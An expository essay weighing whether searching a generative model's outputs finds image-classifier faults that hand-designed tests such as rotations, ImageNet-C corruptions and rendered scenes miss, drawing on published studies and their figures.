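# Can Searching a Generative Model Find Classifier Faults That Hand-Designed Tests Miss?

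## How image classifiers are tested and what a generative model adds

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Nearly all current classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called parameters, are set by training on labelled examples. Some classifiers are used in medicine and driving, where a wrong label can injure someone, so much research aims to find errors before users do. One approach uses a second network, a generator, which turns random numbers into new images resembling its training data. The tester searches these images for ones the classifier gets wrong.

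Given an image x, the classifier computes one score (a logit) for each class. A last step, the softmax, converts the scores into confidences between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and the class with the highest confidence is the answer. A network trained on ImageNet, the standard benchmark collection of photographs, typically has 1,000 classes. The confidences are useful to a tester because a search can measure a drop in confidence in the right label well before the answer changes.

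The usual way to test a classifier is to train it on some of the labelled images and measure its accuracy on the rest. This catches a network that has only memorised its training images, but not one that relies on a coincidence running through the whole collection. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a toy example with pictures of stars and moons, in which the position of each shape matches its class. A network could solve the task by judging shape, counting white pixels (moons are smaller), or looking at position, and a standard network learned to use position. All three rules classify held-out images from the same source correctly, so detecting the network's reliance on position takes a test set in which position no longer matches class.

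The problem also occurs outside toy examples. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, found classifiers that relied on irrelevant cues even though their accuracy did not reveal it. Fully fine-tuned convolutional networks relied on local details that often occur with the class, while weakly supervised transformers (a newer design) relied on global cues such as the environment.

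### Failures and faults

A failure is a single input x for which the classifier's answer, f_pred(x), differs from the correct label, O(x). *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021), which makes the boldest claim for generators, defines a failing test this way.

A fault, or blind spot, is an unwanted reliance or gap that makes a classifier fail on a whole kind of input. Suppose a classifier tells palaces from castles by whether the sky is clear. Two hundred images of palaces under cloud may then produce two hundred failures, all caused by the same fault. Three unrelated failures could be more useful to the developer.

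In ordinary software a programmer can often point to the faulty line, but a network has no such line, and Dunn and colleagues concede that it is hard to define a fault in one. As a working criterion, they say two failures share a fault if the same fix would cure both. This is sensible, but applying it takes a lot of work because fixing a network usually means retraining it.

Chen and colleagues define one kind of fault, reliance on a spurious feature, precisely enough to compute. They count a feature of an image as irrelevant to the task if changing it alone never changes the correct label. An irrelevant feature is spurious if there are two images, differing only in that feature, for which the classifier's scores for the class in question differ by more than a threshold τ. The score can change by more than τ without changing the classifier's answer, so a spurious feature need not cause a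 failure. Because a single pair of images is enough to classify a feature as spurious, the result depends a good deal on the tester's choice of τ.

### The oracle problem

Testing a classifier beyond its held-out images requires new images and a correct label for each. Software testers call a source of correct answers an oracle. No automatic oracle exists for the content of images, and a tester who had one would not need the classifier. People can label images by hand, but *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) describes the great effort this takes. Hand labelling is therefore impractical for a search that tries thousands of candidate images.

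Metamorphic testing, a method from older software testing, can find defects without knowing the correct output. *DeepEvolution* (2019) explains it with the sine function. A tester who does not know the value of sin(x) can still check that a program returns the same number for x and for π − x. If the two differ, the program has a defect. Similarly, an image classifier should give a photograph of a cat the same label after the photograph is turned by five degrees, because it still shows a cat.

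Dunn and colleagues put the idea in a general form, which covers almost every method in this field:

- a labelled image x, which the classifier gets right (the seed image);
- a perturbation function t(x, p), which alters x in a way that the parameter p determines;
- a limit on p, within which the tester assumes that t(x, p) has the same correct label as x.

Testing then means searching for some p within the limit for which f_pred(t(x, p)) ≠ O(x). Each such p gives a failure, provided the assumption about the label holds. No calculation guarantees that assumption, and much of the argument over generated tests is about how often it is false.

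For a hand-designed transformation, p might be an angle of rotation, a change in brightness or the density of artificial fog, and the limit keeps the change mild. Somebody has to devise and write each transformation, which *Software Testing for Machine Learning* calls laborious for systems with many possible inputs. For a pixel perturbation, the function is t(x, p) = x + p, where p is a list of numbers as long as the image, one to add to each pixel value. DeepXplore and DLFuzz, two well-known testing tools, work on pixels directly. Because a neural network is differentiable, a computer can calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel value to reduce the confidence in the right label, change the pixels slightly, and repeat.

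Testers limit the size of a pixel perturbation, which they measure in two main ways. The ℓ2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or ordinary distance. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any one value. For example, in a grey image of three pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the perturbation p = (0.03, −0.04, 0.12) has an ℓ2 size of √(0.0009 + 0.0016 + 0.0144) = 0.13 and an ℓ∞ size of 0.12.

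Dunn and colleagues give typical ImageNet limits of 3 for ℓ2 and 16/255, or about 0.06, for ℓ∞. A change of ℓ2 size 3, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, moves each value by about 0.008, or roughly two of the 256 brightness levels. The limits have to be tight because pixel changes of ℓ2 size 22 can turn a picture into one of a different class.

These sizes match human judgement poorly when an object moves. Suppose the three-pixel image is (1, 0, 0), a white dot at the left end, and the dot slides one place to the right, giving (0, 1, 0). The change is (−1, 1, 0), with an ℓ2 size of 1.41 and an ℓ∞ size of 1, the largest possible, yet a person would say that hardly anything had changed. Likewise, moving a dog across a lawn in a full-size image changes the pixels by more than the usual limits on perturbations allow.

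### Three families of generator

A generator offers another choice of t. It makes each image from a latent vector, which is a list of random numbers, and a small change to those numbers can alter the pose, colour or style of what the image shows. A generator's learned distribution is the range of images it produces and how often it produces each kind. Three families of generator matter for testing.

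Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced **generative adversarial networks (GANs)** in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator G turns a latent vector z into an image G(z), and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. Training adjusts D to raise, and G to lower, the average of log D(x) over real images x plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random z. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with unlimited capacity, the optimum is reached when G reproduces the data distribution exactly and D returns ½ for every image. Real networks have no such guarantee, and the paper warned that G may map many different z to the same image, a defect now called mode dropping. To generate images of a chosen class, Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, gave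 the class label to both networks during training. In their demonstration, supplying a digit label and a random z of only 100 numbers produced an image of that digit. Some designs also allow control at individual layers of the generator. StyleGAN converts z into a separate list of numbers for each layer, and the early layers control pose and shape while the late ones control texture and lighting.

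*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced **variational autoencoders (VAEs)**, which consist of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an image into a mean and a spread for each number in the latent vector. Training draws a random vector from the resulting distribution, and the decoder rebuilds the image from it. Training aims to keep both the error in the rebuilt image and the Kullback–Leibler divergence small. The divergence measures how far the encoder's distributions are from a standard normal distribution. Keeping it small makes the latent space smooth, so that a random vector drawn from the normal distribution decodes to a plausible image. VAE images tend to be blurrier than those of a GAN, but a VAE has the advantage that testers can start from a real image. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola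 and colleagues, 2024) used VAEs with no class input. It encoded a labelled test image and then altered the latent vector, so the label came from the original image.

*Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015) introduced **diffusion models**, and *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) made them produce high-quality images. Training mixes a real image x₀ with random noise ε to give x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε, where a_t shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises to 1,000. The network receives x_t and t, and training reduces the squared difference between its output and the true ε. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise at step 1,000 and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step down to 0. The starting noise serves as the latent vector, and in the original models it is as large as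 the image. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) reduced the computation by first compressing images with an autoencoder and running the diffusion on the compressed version. It also added a way to steer the image with text. A language network turns the prompt into lists of numbers, and connections known as cross-attention feed these into the denoising network at every step.

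Users can adjust how closely a diffusion model follows a class name or prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network to predict the noise both with the class name and without it. To make an image, they used (1 + w) times the first prediction minus w times the second. Raising w gives cleaner images that are more typical of the class but less varied. GANs have a similar control, truncation, which narrows the range of the latent vector. A tester who uses either control to make the labels more trustworthy also gets fewer of the unusual images that a classifier might misclassify.

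### The question

With a class-conditional generator, the perturbation function becomes t(G(z, y), p) = G(z + p, y), where y is the requested class. For example, the program generates an image of a palace, checks that the classifier predicts "palace", and then varies p until the prediction changes. Dunn and colleagues alter the generator's internal activations as well as z. Maryam and colleagues used a genetic algorithm with a population of 25 latent vectors. In each round, it kept the vectors with the smallest gap between the classifier's confidence in the right class and in the next most likely class, recombined them, and added random noise. It stopped after at most 250 rounds. Using y as the correct label now assumes that the generator produced an image of the requested class and that the image still shows that class after the change.

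Such searches differ greatly in computing time. For ImageNet images, Maryam and colleagues' VAE took about 12 milliseconds per image, their GAN 21 milliseconds, and their diffusion model nearly two seconds. Any comparison therefore has to fix the computing time and test whether, for a given classifier, searching a generator's output reveals faults that pixel perturbations and hand-designed transformations cannot.

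A hand-designed test can find a fault once somebody knows to look for it. For example, somebody who knows that a classifier identifies palaces by the sky can write a program to replace the sky in test images. The interesting claim is that searching a generative model can find this fault when nobody has thought of skies. Maryam and colleagues describe counting failures within a budget as the standard way to compare tools, but this does not test the claim, because a tool can find many failures caused by faults that a simpler test would also have found.

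Dunn and colleagues argue that searching a generative model can find faults that hand-designed tests miss, because a generator trained on images learns much of their natural variation, including kinds that no designer would think to list. Defenders of hand-designed tests reply that a person who writes a transformation knows what it changes and has good reason to think the correct label stays the same, so when the classifier fails, the tester probably knows why. A sceptic about generators can accept that hand-written lists are incomplete but object that generators have gaps too, especially unlikely pairings of object and surroundings, which are rare in the generator's training data and are also where a classifier is most likely to fail.

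## The case for searching a generator's output

Dunn and colleagues claim that their search finds faults that earlier methods cannot. The argument behind the claim has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many real faults concern features that vary in natural images, such as the position, colour and texture of objects or the setting around them.
2. Nobody can list all these features in advance.
3. A generator trained on natural images encodes many of them, including some that people have no name for.
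4. So a search over the generator's internal features can reach faults that lie outside any fixed list of tests.

The first premise rests on how people collect data. Dunn and colleagues think image collections very commonly, and perhaps inevitably, contain accidental features that predict the label. Nothing in ordinary training stops a classifier from relying on them. Pixel perturbations expose different weaknesses. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, complained that a classifier is unlikely to meet perturbed images in use, so these images give little insight into how it decides. *SINVAD* (2020), which brought generator search into software testing, adds that when odd pixel values in one region cause a mistake, it is unclear to developers how to fix the network or whether the mistake matters.

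As for the second premise, a hand-written transformation makes the same narrow change to every image. To recolour a dog's fur, a program would first have to find the dog, and no simple rule does that for every picture. Dunn and colleagues also argue that classifiers need not use the features people would think of. A network that separates lions from sunflowers can do well by detecting fur, without detecting legs, which are often hidden or outside the frame. Other useful features, such as the largest value that some filter takes over part of the image, may have no description in ordinary words, so a designer could not list them.

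This second reason also means that the faults for which a tester most needs a generator may be the hardest to diagnose. If a failure depends on a feature that has no name, the developer is not much better off than with a failure caused by odd pixel values. When Dunn and colleagues tested EfficientNet-B4, one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers of its day, they found many failures but could not attribute them to reliance on a single nameable feature.

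The third premise is that a GAN's generator learns to reproduce whatever features the discriminator can detect, without anyone having to name them. Dunn and colleagues cite earlier studies of GANs which found that different layers, and even neurons, correspond to different kinds of feature. Moving the latent vector along a straight line can also change the zoom, or the position and rotation of an object. This is good evidence that a generator encodes some features in a form that a search can use, but it doesn't show how many. That gap doesn't undermine the argument, which concludes only that the search can reach some faults outside the list. How many it reaches, and how much computing time it takes, are separate questions.

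A test that uses a generator can still have the limits of a hand-designed one. DeepRoad, a testing tool for driving systems, uses a generator to show the same road in sun, rain and snow, and other tools train a generator to control attributes that people have labelled. Dunn and colleagues object that choosing the attribute beforehand gives the tester control but narrows the test, just as writing a transformation by hand does. They argue that the search must be able to change anything the generator encodes.

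### From latent vectors to activations

The earliest searches changed only the latent vector. Zhao and colleagues trained a GAN on unlabelled images, and then trained a second network, the inverter, to estimate the latent vector of any given image. For a test image x, their search looks for

z* = the vector z closest to I(x) for which f(G(z)) ≠ f(x),

where I is the inverter, G the generator and f the classifier's answer. The program samples 5,000 random vectors very close to I(x). If none of the resulting images changes the classifier's answer, it widens the range by 0.01 and samples again. Once some images do change the answer, it keeps the one whose vector is closest to I(x). A variant that starts with a wide range and narrows it ran about four times as fast. Neither version uses the classifier's gradients, so both also work on random forests, which are classifiers built from decision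 trees.

Dimming the vertical stroke of a handwritten 5 made LeNet, an early convolutional network, classify it as a 3. For photographs of churches and towers, the search changed the classifier's label from "church" to "tower" by sharpening a roof, narrowing a building or changing a tree into a tower. The tree example may not reveal a fault, since the altered picture does contain a tower. The classifier was also poor, with an accuracy of 71.3%.

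Zhao and colleagues measured how far the latent vector had to move to make a classifier fail. The average distance was 1.24 for a random forest with 90.45% accuracy and 1.61 for LeNet, with 98.71%. Across 80 digit classifiers, the distance rose with accuracy, so they proposed using it to compare classifiers without labelled data. That could be useful, but the distance doesn't identify what causes the failures.

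Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, did without a starting photograph. They made digits and faces from scratch with a class-conditional GAN, and they replaced random sampling with gradient descent on the latent vector. Their loss, the quantity that the descent reduces, adds up three terms:

- the negative logarithm of the classifier's confidence in a chosen wrong class;
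- a penalty on any latent number that moves more than a small ε from its random starting value;
- the negative logarithm of a second classifier's confidence in the class that the tester requested.

The penalty on movement keeps the searches from all ending at the same image. The second classifier, which Song and colleagues trained along with the GAN, is meant to keep the image in the requested class.

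Small changes to a generator's latent numbers can be enough to change a classifier's score substantially. Suppose the score depends roughly linearly on the m latent numbers. If the search moves each number by ε in whichever direction lowers the score, the m small effects add up to a total proportional to εm. With 100 numbers, a weight of about 1 on each and ε = 0.1, the score falls by about 10. Tiny changes to many pixels can have a large effect for the same reason.

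Song and colleagues then tried their search on digit classifiers with a mathematical guarantee against small pixel changes. For the stronger of two such classifiers, no method that changes each pixel by up to 0.1 can succeed on more than 5.8% of images. They generated 1,000 misclassified images for each digit, and human labellers agreed that 88.8% of them showed the digit requested. The two percentages aren't comparable, because the second is a share of images that were all misclassified by construction. Song and colleagues note that they had not broken the guarantee. Still, a classifier can evidently meet a strict guarantee about small pixel changes and fail on many other images.

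*SINVAD* used a VAE and a genetic algorithm on handwritten digits and on house numbers from street photographs. In one experiment, it ran the same simple search twice, once over raw pixels and once over the latent vector, for an image with a set value on a measure of how unusual an input is for the network. The two searches did about equally well on the measure, but the pixel search ended with something like static, while the latent search ended with a recognisable digit. So a generator helps keep a search among plausible images even when the tester sets no limit on distance from a seed.

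Another experiment in *SINVAD* comes closer to finding a fault. It trained digit classifiers on data with varying proportions of wrong labels for 0 and 1. The proportion of searches that found an image of one digit classified as the other rose steadily with the proportion of wrong labels, while the error rate on the ordinary test set rose only when a great many labels were wrong. The latent search therefore detected a real defect in training at a lower proportion of wrong labels than the held-out images did, although the experiment used small images of digits and few network designs.

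However, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) objected in *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* that a small change to the latent vector can alter a picture greatly or make it unrealistic. They instead searched the style numbers and random noise that StyleGAN takes as input at each layer. In a StyleGAN trained on bedrooms, the style numbers control the camera's viewpoint at the top layers, the furniture at the middle layers, and colours and materials at the bottom layers. Changing the classifier's answer usually took between two and ten gradient steps.

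In *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) changed the generator's activations directly. They claimed to be the first to go beyond the generator's input, but Poursaeed and colleagues had already searched numbers that enter the generator at every layer, so the claim holds only if those numbers count as inputs. The practical advance is that the search works with any generator that a programmer can split into layers, and no longer depends on StyleGAN's special design. Researchers have also continued to search along directions with a known meaning. *Transcending Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), for instance, uses a GAN to move real images along specific semantic directions until the classifier fails.

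### The search through BigGAN

For ImageNet, Dunn's group at Oxford used BigGAN, a large class-conditional GAN. A search for a palace that the classifier calls a castle goes as follows:

1. Draw a random latent vector z and generate the seed image G(z, palace). Discard it unless the classifier answers "palace".
2. At each chosen layer i, set up a tensor p_i, which is a block of numbers with one entry for each activation in that layer. Every entry starts at 0.
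3. Run the generator again on the same z, adding p_i to the output of layer i before passing the result on. If g_i is the original layer and a is its input, the new output is g_i(a) + p_i.
4. Give the resulting image x to the classifier and compute the loss L = max f_y(x) − f_t(x) + c. Here f_t(x) is the confidence in the target class (castle), the maximum runs over all other classes y, and c is a margin that the tester chooses.
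5. Calculate how L depends on every entry of every p_i, and move all the entries slightly in the direction that lowers L.
6. Repeat from step 3 until L falls below 0, and then compare the final image with the seed.

Step 5 works as it does in a search over pixels, except that the calculation also runs through the generator. Gradients direct the search far better than random sampling does, but using them requires access to the classifier's parameters, which Zhao and colleagues did not need.

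Suppose the margin c is 0.1, and the classifier gives the seed a confidence of 0.7 for palace and 0.2 for castle. The loss is 0.7 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. Some steps later the confidences might be 0.45 and 0.48. The classifier now labels the image "castle", but the loss is still 0.07, so the search continues. At 0.40 and 0.55 the loss is −0.05 and the search stops. The margin therefore excludes images for which the classifier has nearly equal confidence in the two classes. The loss in the 2020 paper had no margin and reached its minimum as soon as the target became the top class.

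Naming a target also helps the tester interpret the result, because the differences between the two pictures are evidence of what the classifier uses to tell palaces from castles. But the loss measures only whether the classifier fails, not whether the sky or the windows changed, so a person has to work out the fault by comparing the pictures. Dunn and colleagues report an average of 0.8 minutes per test on a machine with a high-end graphics card, so a thousand tests would take about 13 hours.

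The final image must still show a palace, and the method relies on small changes to achieve this. It measures their size by the ℓ2 norm of all the p_i joined into a single list. Dunn and colleagues in 2020 kept the changes small with a limit that grows during the search. The limit starts at 1, and after each step the program multiplies it by 1.03 and adds 0.1, so it is 1.13 after one step, about 2.5 after ten and about 15.7 after fifty. The search ends soon after the limit becomes large enough for a failure, so the change should be close to the smallest that causes one. A faster-growing limit would save time but lead to larger changes.

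When the search could alter every layer, it needed changes with an average size of 4.2 for ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, and 36 for EfficientNet-B4. The growing limit first allows these sizes after 19 and 75 steps, respectively. In 2021, Dunn and colleagues found that they did not need a penalty on size, because the entries start at 0 and the steps are small, so the total was acceptably small when the classifier failed. In both cases, size is only a proxy for whether a person would still call the picture a palace. The group used human judges to check that separately.

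The size of a change is meaningful only if equal amounts have similar effects on different neurons. Suppose one neuron's activation usually lies between −1 and 1 and another's between −0.1 and 0.1. Adding 0.5 shifts the first by a quarter of its range and pushes the second far outside its own. The 2020 version therefore measures the standard deviation σ of each neuron's activation and adds p × σ instead of p. If the two standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.05, an entry of 1 adds 0.5 to the first neuron and 0.05 to the second. Even then, changes of equal size could look very different in the final picture, depending on which neurons they affected. Dunn and colleagues did not consider this a serious problem, because the classifiers of the time failed after small changes, but they expected it to matter more as classifiers improved.

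The choice of layers determines what kind of change the search can make. In a version of BigGAN that produces images of 128 by 128 pixels, the first layer outputs a grid of 4 by 4 positions, so each position corresponds to at least 32 by 32 pixels. Later blocks enlarge the grid until it matches the image, and the later layers fill in detail to suit any change made in the first. If the change moves a mountain, for example, they can redraw its edges and the sky behind it. Near the end of the generator, each position corresponds to about one pixel and few layers remain, so a change there can alter a patch of texture but cannot move the mountain. In their 2021 experiments, Dunn and colleagues changed only the first six of 18 layers because they wanted features that people would recognise.

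In the 2020 paper, the classifier's label for a volcano changed to "goldfish" after the sky darkened, lava erupted, the slope flattened slightly and rocks appeared in the foreground. Its label for a sea snake changed to "crossword" after the snake moved and the sea floor grew rougher. People would be unlikely to include either combination in a list of transformations, so these examples support the argument's conclusion well. The volcano example also shows how hard it can be to name a fault when four things change at once. The classifier also labelled a mountain tent a "Norwich terrier" after the mountains flattened and a rock formation appeared that Dunn and colleagues call "suspiciously dog-shaped". The gradient can evidently add something that looks like the target class, which makes the classifier's mistake more forgivable than if it had responded to a dark sky.

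### How far the images move in pixels

Limits on pixel perturbations exclude most changes of this kind. Suppose a greyscale picture of a palace includes 2,500 pixels of clear sky, and the sky darkens by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The change has an ℓ2 size of √(2,500 × 0.4²) = 20 and an ℓ∞ size of 0.4, while the usual limits are 3 and 16/255 (about 0.06). To stay within the ℓ2 limit, a tester could darken each sky pixel by only 3/√2,500 = 0.06, even with the rest of the picture untouched, which is too little to look like a change in the weather. The sky in this example covers only about 5% of a 224 by 224 image. If it covered half, each sky pixel could change by only about 0.02.

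Raising the limit does not solve the problem. An ℓ2 size of 20 is close to the 22 at which pixel changes can turn a picture into one of a different class, so a limit loose enough to allow the darker sky would also allow many other changes. Song and colleagues tried something similar with digits, raising the limit on the change to each pixel to 0.31. At that limit, pixel changes fooled one of the guaranteed classifiers about as often as their generated digits did. They then showed people a real digit next to one that was either generated or made by pixel changes, and asked them to pick out the fake. The generated digits were clearly harder to spot, but people still picked them out 76.8% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the pixel changes and 50% expected from guessing.

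Dunn and colleagues ran searches from 1,000 seeds and measured the distance between each seed and the final image. By both measures, all the final images were much further from their seeds than the usual limits allow. Many of the ℓ∞ distances were close to 1.0, the largest possible. An ℓ∞ limit of 1.0 would allow a pixel perturbation to replace the picture with any other.

The ℓ2 result is more informative than the ℓ∞ result, because nearly any movement of an object can give an ℓ∞ size close to 1, as the sliding white dot did. Together, the two results show that a pixel search from the same seed, within the usual limits, could not have produced these images.

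A pixel search might have found the same faults, so Dunn and colleagues also tested whether their failures carried over to classifiers trained to resist pixel changes. What a pixel search finds also depends on the seed, the image it starts from. The generator's search moves in small steps, so the last image before the classifier's answer changed may be quite close to the first one after it. A pixel search starting from that earlier image might well have found a failure within the usual limits on pixel changes. But to get that image, the tester would have needed the generator or a photograph that happened to resemble it.

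The distances are also irrelevant to hand-designed transformations, which have never had to stay within pixel limits. A program that darkens a whole picture by 0.4 easily exceeds both limits. But darkening only the sky still requires someone to think of that change. The case for using a generator over hand-designed tests therefore depends on the second premise, and pixel measurements do not strengthen that case.

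### Limits that the authors accept

Generated images can look odd, but Dunn and colleagues say they need not be realistic as long as people can recognise the class. If a classifier correctly identifies an unrealistic palace but switches to "castle" when clouds appear, it is relying on the wrong features. The researchers also argue that anyone who wants classifiers to agree with people should care about unrealistic but recognisable images.

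This is a good answer when the fault is reliance on an irrelevant feature. The classifier got the seed right even though the seed may be as unrealistic as the final image, so the change between them is the likely cause of the error. But the answer gives up part of the original case for searching a generator. Zhao and colleagues wanted natural images because a classifier will encounter them in use, and *SINVAD* aimed to identify real-world situations in which a classifier fails. A tester who gives up realism can still show that a classifier relies on the sky, but needs other evidence that this will cause errors on photographs.

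Dunn and colleagues also accept that GANs drop modes. They answer that a generator need only represent enough of the data to expose some faults, and that a VAE or another generator without this defect could replace the GAN. This answer supports the claim that the search can find faults, but it limits what a tester can conclude from a search that finds none. If the classifier labels no generated palace "castle", the tester cannot tell from the search alone whether the classifier is sound or the generator is unable to produce the palace that would expose the fault. Dunn and colleagues do not expect the method to detect every fault, and in the 2020 paper they present it as one tool among several.

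## The case for hand-designed perturbations

Unlike a generator search, a hand-written test can give a definite result even when it finds no failures. Suppose a developer requires a traffic-sign classifier to recognize signs that lean by up to 30 degrees. A program can rotate every test photograph by each whole degree in that range. If the classifier is right every time, it has met the requirement on those photographs at those angles. If it fails at 12 degrees, the developer knows what changed, by how much, and what the answer should have been.

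Another team can exactly repeat a hand-designed perturbation, such as a 12-degree rotation. Most need only a few lines of code, and they don't require a generative model, which could introduce errors of its own. A designer can also simulate conditions that nobody photographed, for example by adding frost to pictures taken in summer.

### Turning a requirement into a test

The argument depends on knowing how large a change can be before the label becomes doubtful. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) measured this limit. It derives two requirements from the rule that a change which doesn't affect people's answers shouldn't affect the classifier's either. Correctness-preservation requires accuracy on the changed images to be at least as high as on the originals. Prediction-preservation, which needs no labels, requires the classifier to keep its earlier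 answers as consistently as it does when the changes are minimal.

Hu and colleagues measured the size of a change to a picture as Δv = 1 − VIF, where VIF (visual information fidelity) is an existing measure of image quality that equals 1 when nothing has been lost. They set Δv to 0 for changes that people cannot see or that improve the picture. About 2,000 people saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and answered whether each one showed a car. The team tested eight transformations, using 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures for each, and five people judged each picture. People's accuracy held up until Δv reached 0.84 for frost, 0.98 for defocus blur and 0.48 for random colour changes.

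These limits barely changed when the team recalculated them from random subsets of 60% of the images. The limits from one experiment can therefore be used for many other images from the same source. A generator search, however, changes something different in each image, so people have to judge the results afresh.

None of the 13 classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. A classifier passed only if the data made any fall in accuracy unlikely, so even a small fall could mean failure. Under added noise, ResNet-50's accuracy at recognising cars fell only from 99.53% to 99.08%. Some classifiers of small CIFAR-10 images did much worse, and one lost eight percentage points when the contrast changed.

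### Pixel attacks, rotations and shifts

Bounded pixel attacks leave the least doubt that the original label still applies, because the usual size limits make the change almost invisible. After each step of the search, the program reduces any change above the limit to the limit itself, so with a limit of 16/255, a change of 20/255 becomes 16/255. For some networks, such as the digit classifiers that Song and colleagues attacked, a mathematical proof can also rule out errors from every change within the limit, which no search can do.

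Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, studied changes that people notice but consider harmless. Their transformation has three parameters: an angle θ, a sideways shift δu and a vertical shift δv. Measured from the centre of the image, the pixel at (u, v) moves to

(u cos θ − v sin θ + δu, u sin θ + v cos θ + δv).

When the program rotates or shifts an image, it interpolates between pixels where necessary and fills the gaps with black. These changes also need limits, since a 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image.

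Three parameters are few enough that a program can try a whole grid of values. The grid had 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, which gave 775 versions of each image. A ResNet-50 classified 76% of ImageNet images correctly before any change, 63% after one random change, and 31% when it had to be right on all 775 versions. Gradient descent, which works well on pixels, was no better at finding errors here than a single random change, because the loss has many small peaks where the search gets stuck. Accuracy still fell from 74% to 15% when the researchers put the images on a larger black canvas so that nothing was cut off, so parts of the object leaving the frame does not fully explain the fall.

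A developer who knows that a classifier is weak on rotated images can train it to handle them. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised grid accuracy on ImageNet from 31% to 53%. Training against pixel attacks did not solve the problem, and on handwritten digits it lowered grid accuracy from 26% to 1.2%.

Larger training sets have not removed the weakness. *Lost in Translation* (2024) shifted images by one pixel and checked whether a network still matched each to the same stored image. DINOv2, a large network from Meta trained on 142 million unlabelled images, did so less than 85% of the time, and less than 63% of the time when the tester chose the worst shift. A different match may still belong to the right class, so the label would change less often than the match.

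### ImageNet-C and graded corruptions

Pixel attacks and grid searches look for the worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wanted to know how classifiers do on average in ordinary bad conditions. They built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five levels of severity:

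- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, as in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, which bit errors can cause.
- **Blur:** poor focus, frosted glass, a moving camera, and a camera moving quickly towards the object.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- **Digital:** changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

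Where possible, the program varies the effect between pictures, for example by drawing a new fog cloud each time.

To score a classifier on one corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its error rates at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. If a classifier's error rates add up to 200% and AlexNet's to 400%, the score is 50%. ResNet-50 averaged 76.7% over all 15 corruptions, compared with 100% for AlexNet by definition, but it also made far fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%). When the researchers counted only the increase in errors that corruption caused, ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet. Ordinary test accuracy had not revealed this. The separate scores also show that progress was slower on some corruptions than on others. ResNet-50 scored 57% on brightness but 89% on frosted glass.

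Newer networks do better, and *DINOv3* (2025) reports the best results on ImageNet-C among the models it compares. But *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that six networks from the CLIP and DINOv2 families were generally not robust to nine common image changes. Developers build many classifiers on these networks, and frosted-glass blur alone cut the accuracy of one ImageNet classifier by 9.4%.

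At high severities, the tester can no longer assume that the original label still applies. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 because it often hides the object, but Hu and colleagues found that ImageNet-C's noise, defocus blur and frost stay within what people can tolerate, and that only its brightness changes go too far. These findings are compatible because people can recognise a car under noise that would prevent them from choosing among a thousand classes, so a tester needs a separate limit for each task.

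Artificial corruptions also help predict failures on real photographs. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ranked images by a classifier's average confidence in the right label under nine corruptions at two severities, then compared the ranking with failures on photographs of the same images taken from a screen or a print. Across 44 classifiers, the 20% of images with the lowest average confidence accounted for 67% of the failures on mild screen photographs and 45% on mild print photographs. Ranking by confidence on the clean image alone found 58% and 36%. The corruptions therefore added useful information, though a tester could get most of the benefit from the clean images alone.

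### Simulators and renderers

A renderer lets the tester change the scene before the program draws the picture. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built 3DB for this purpose. The tester supplies three-dimensional models of objects and a set of surroundings, then chooses what to vary, such as pose, zoom, background or surface texture. 3DB renders many combinations and records the classifier's answers. The tester knows the correct label for each picture because they chose the object.

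A designer can test a classifier on objects that hardly exist. Leclerc and colleagues put seven animal skins on eight objects, including a teapot and a banana. The new skins cut a ResNet-18's accuracy by 90–95% on images it had classified correctly with the original surface. The network usually predicted the class that matched the texture.

In another experiment, the classifier did worse on a coffee mug when the camera could see inside it. The researchers noticed that mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, so they wrote a control that filled the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee. The classifier gave the same answer for every mixture from only 20.7% of the viewpoints, and it was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. One researcher went from hypothesis to result in less than a day. The hand-designed test exposed reliance on a spurious feature, the kind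 of fault that supporters of generators hope to find, but someone first had to suspect that the coffee affected the classifier's answer.

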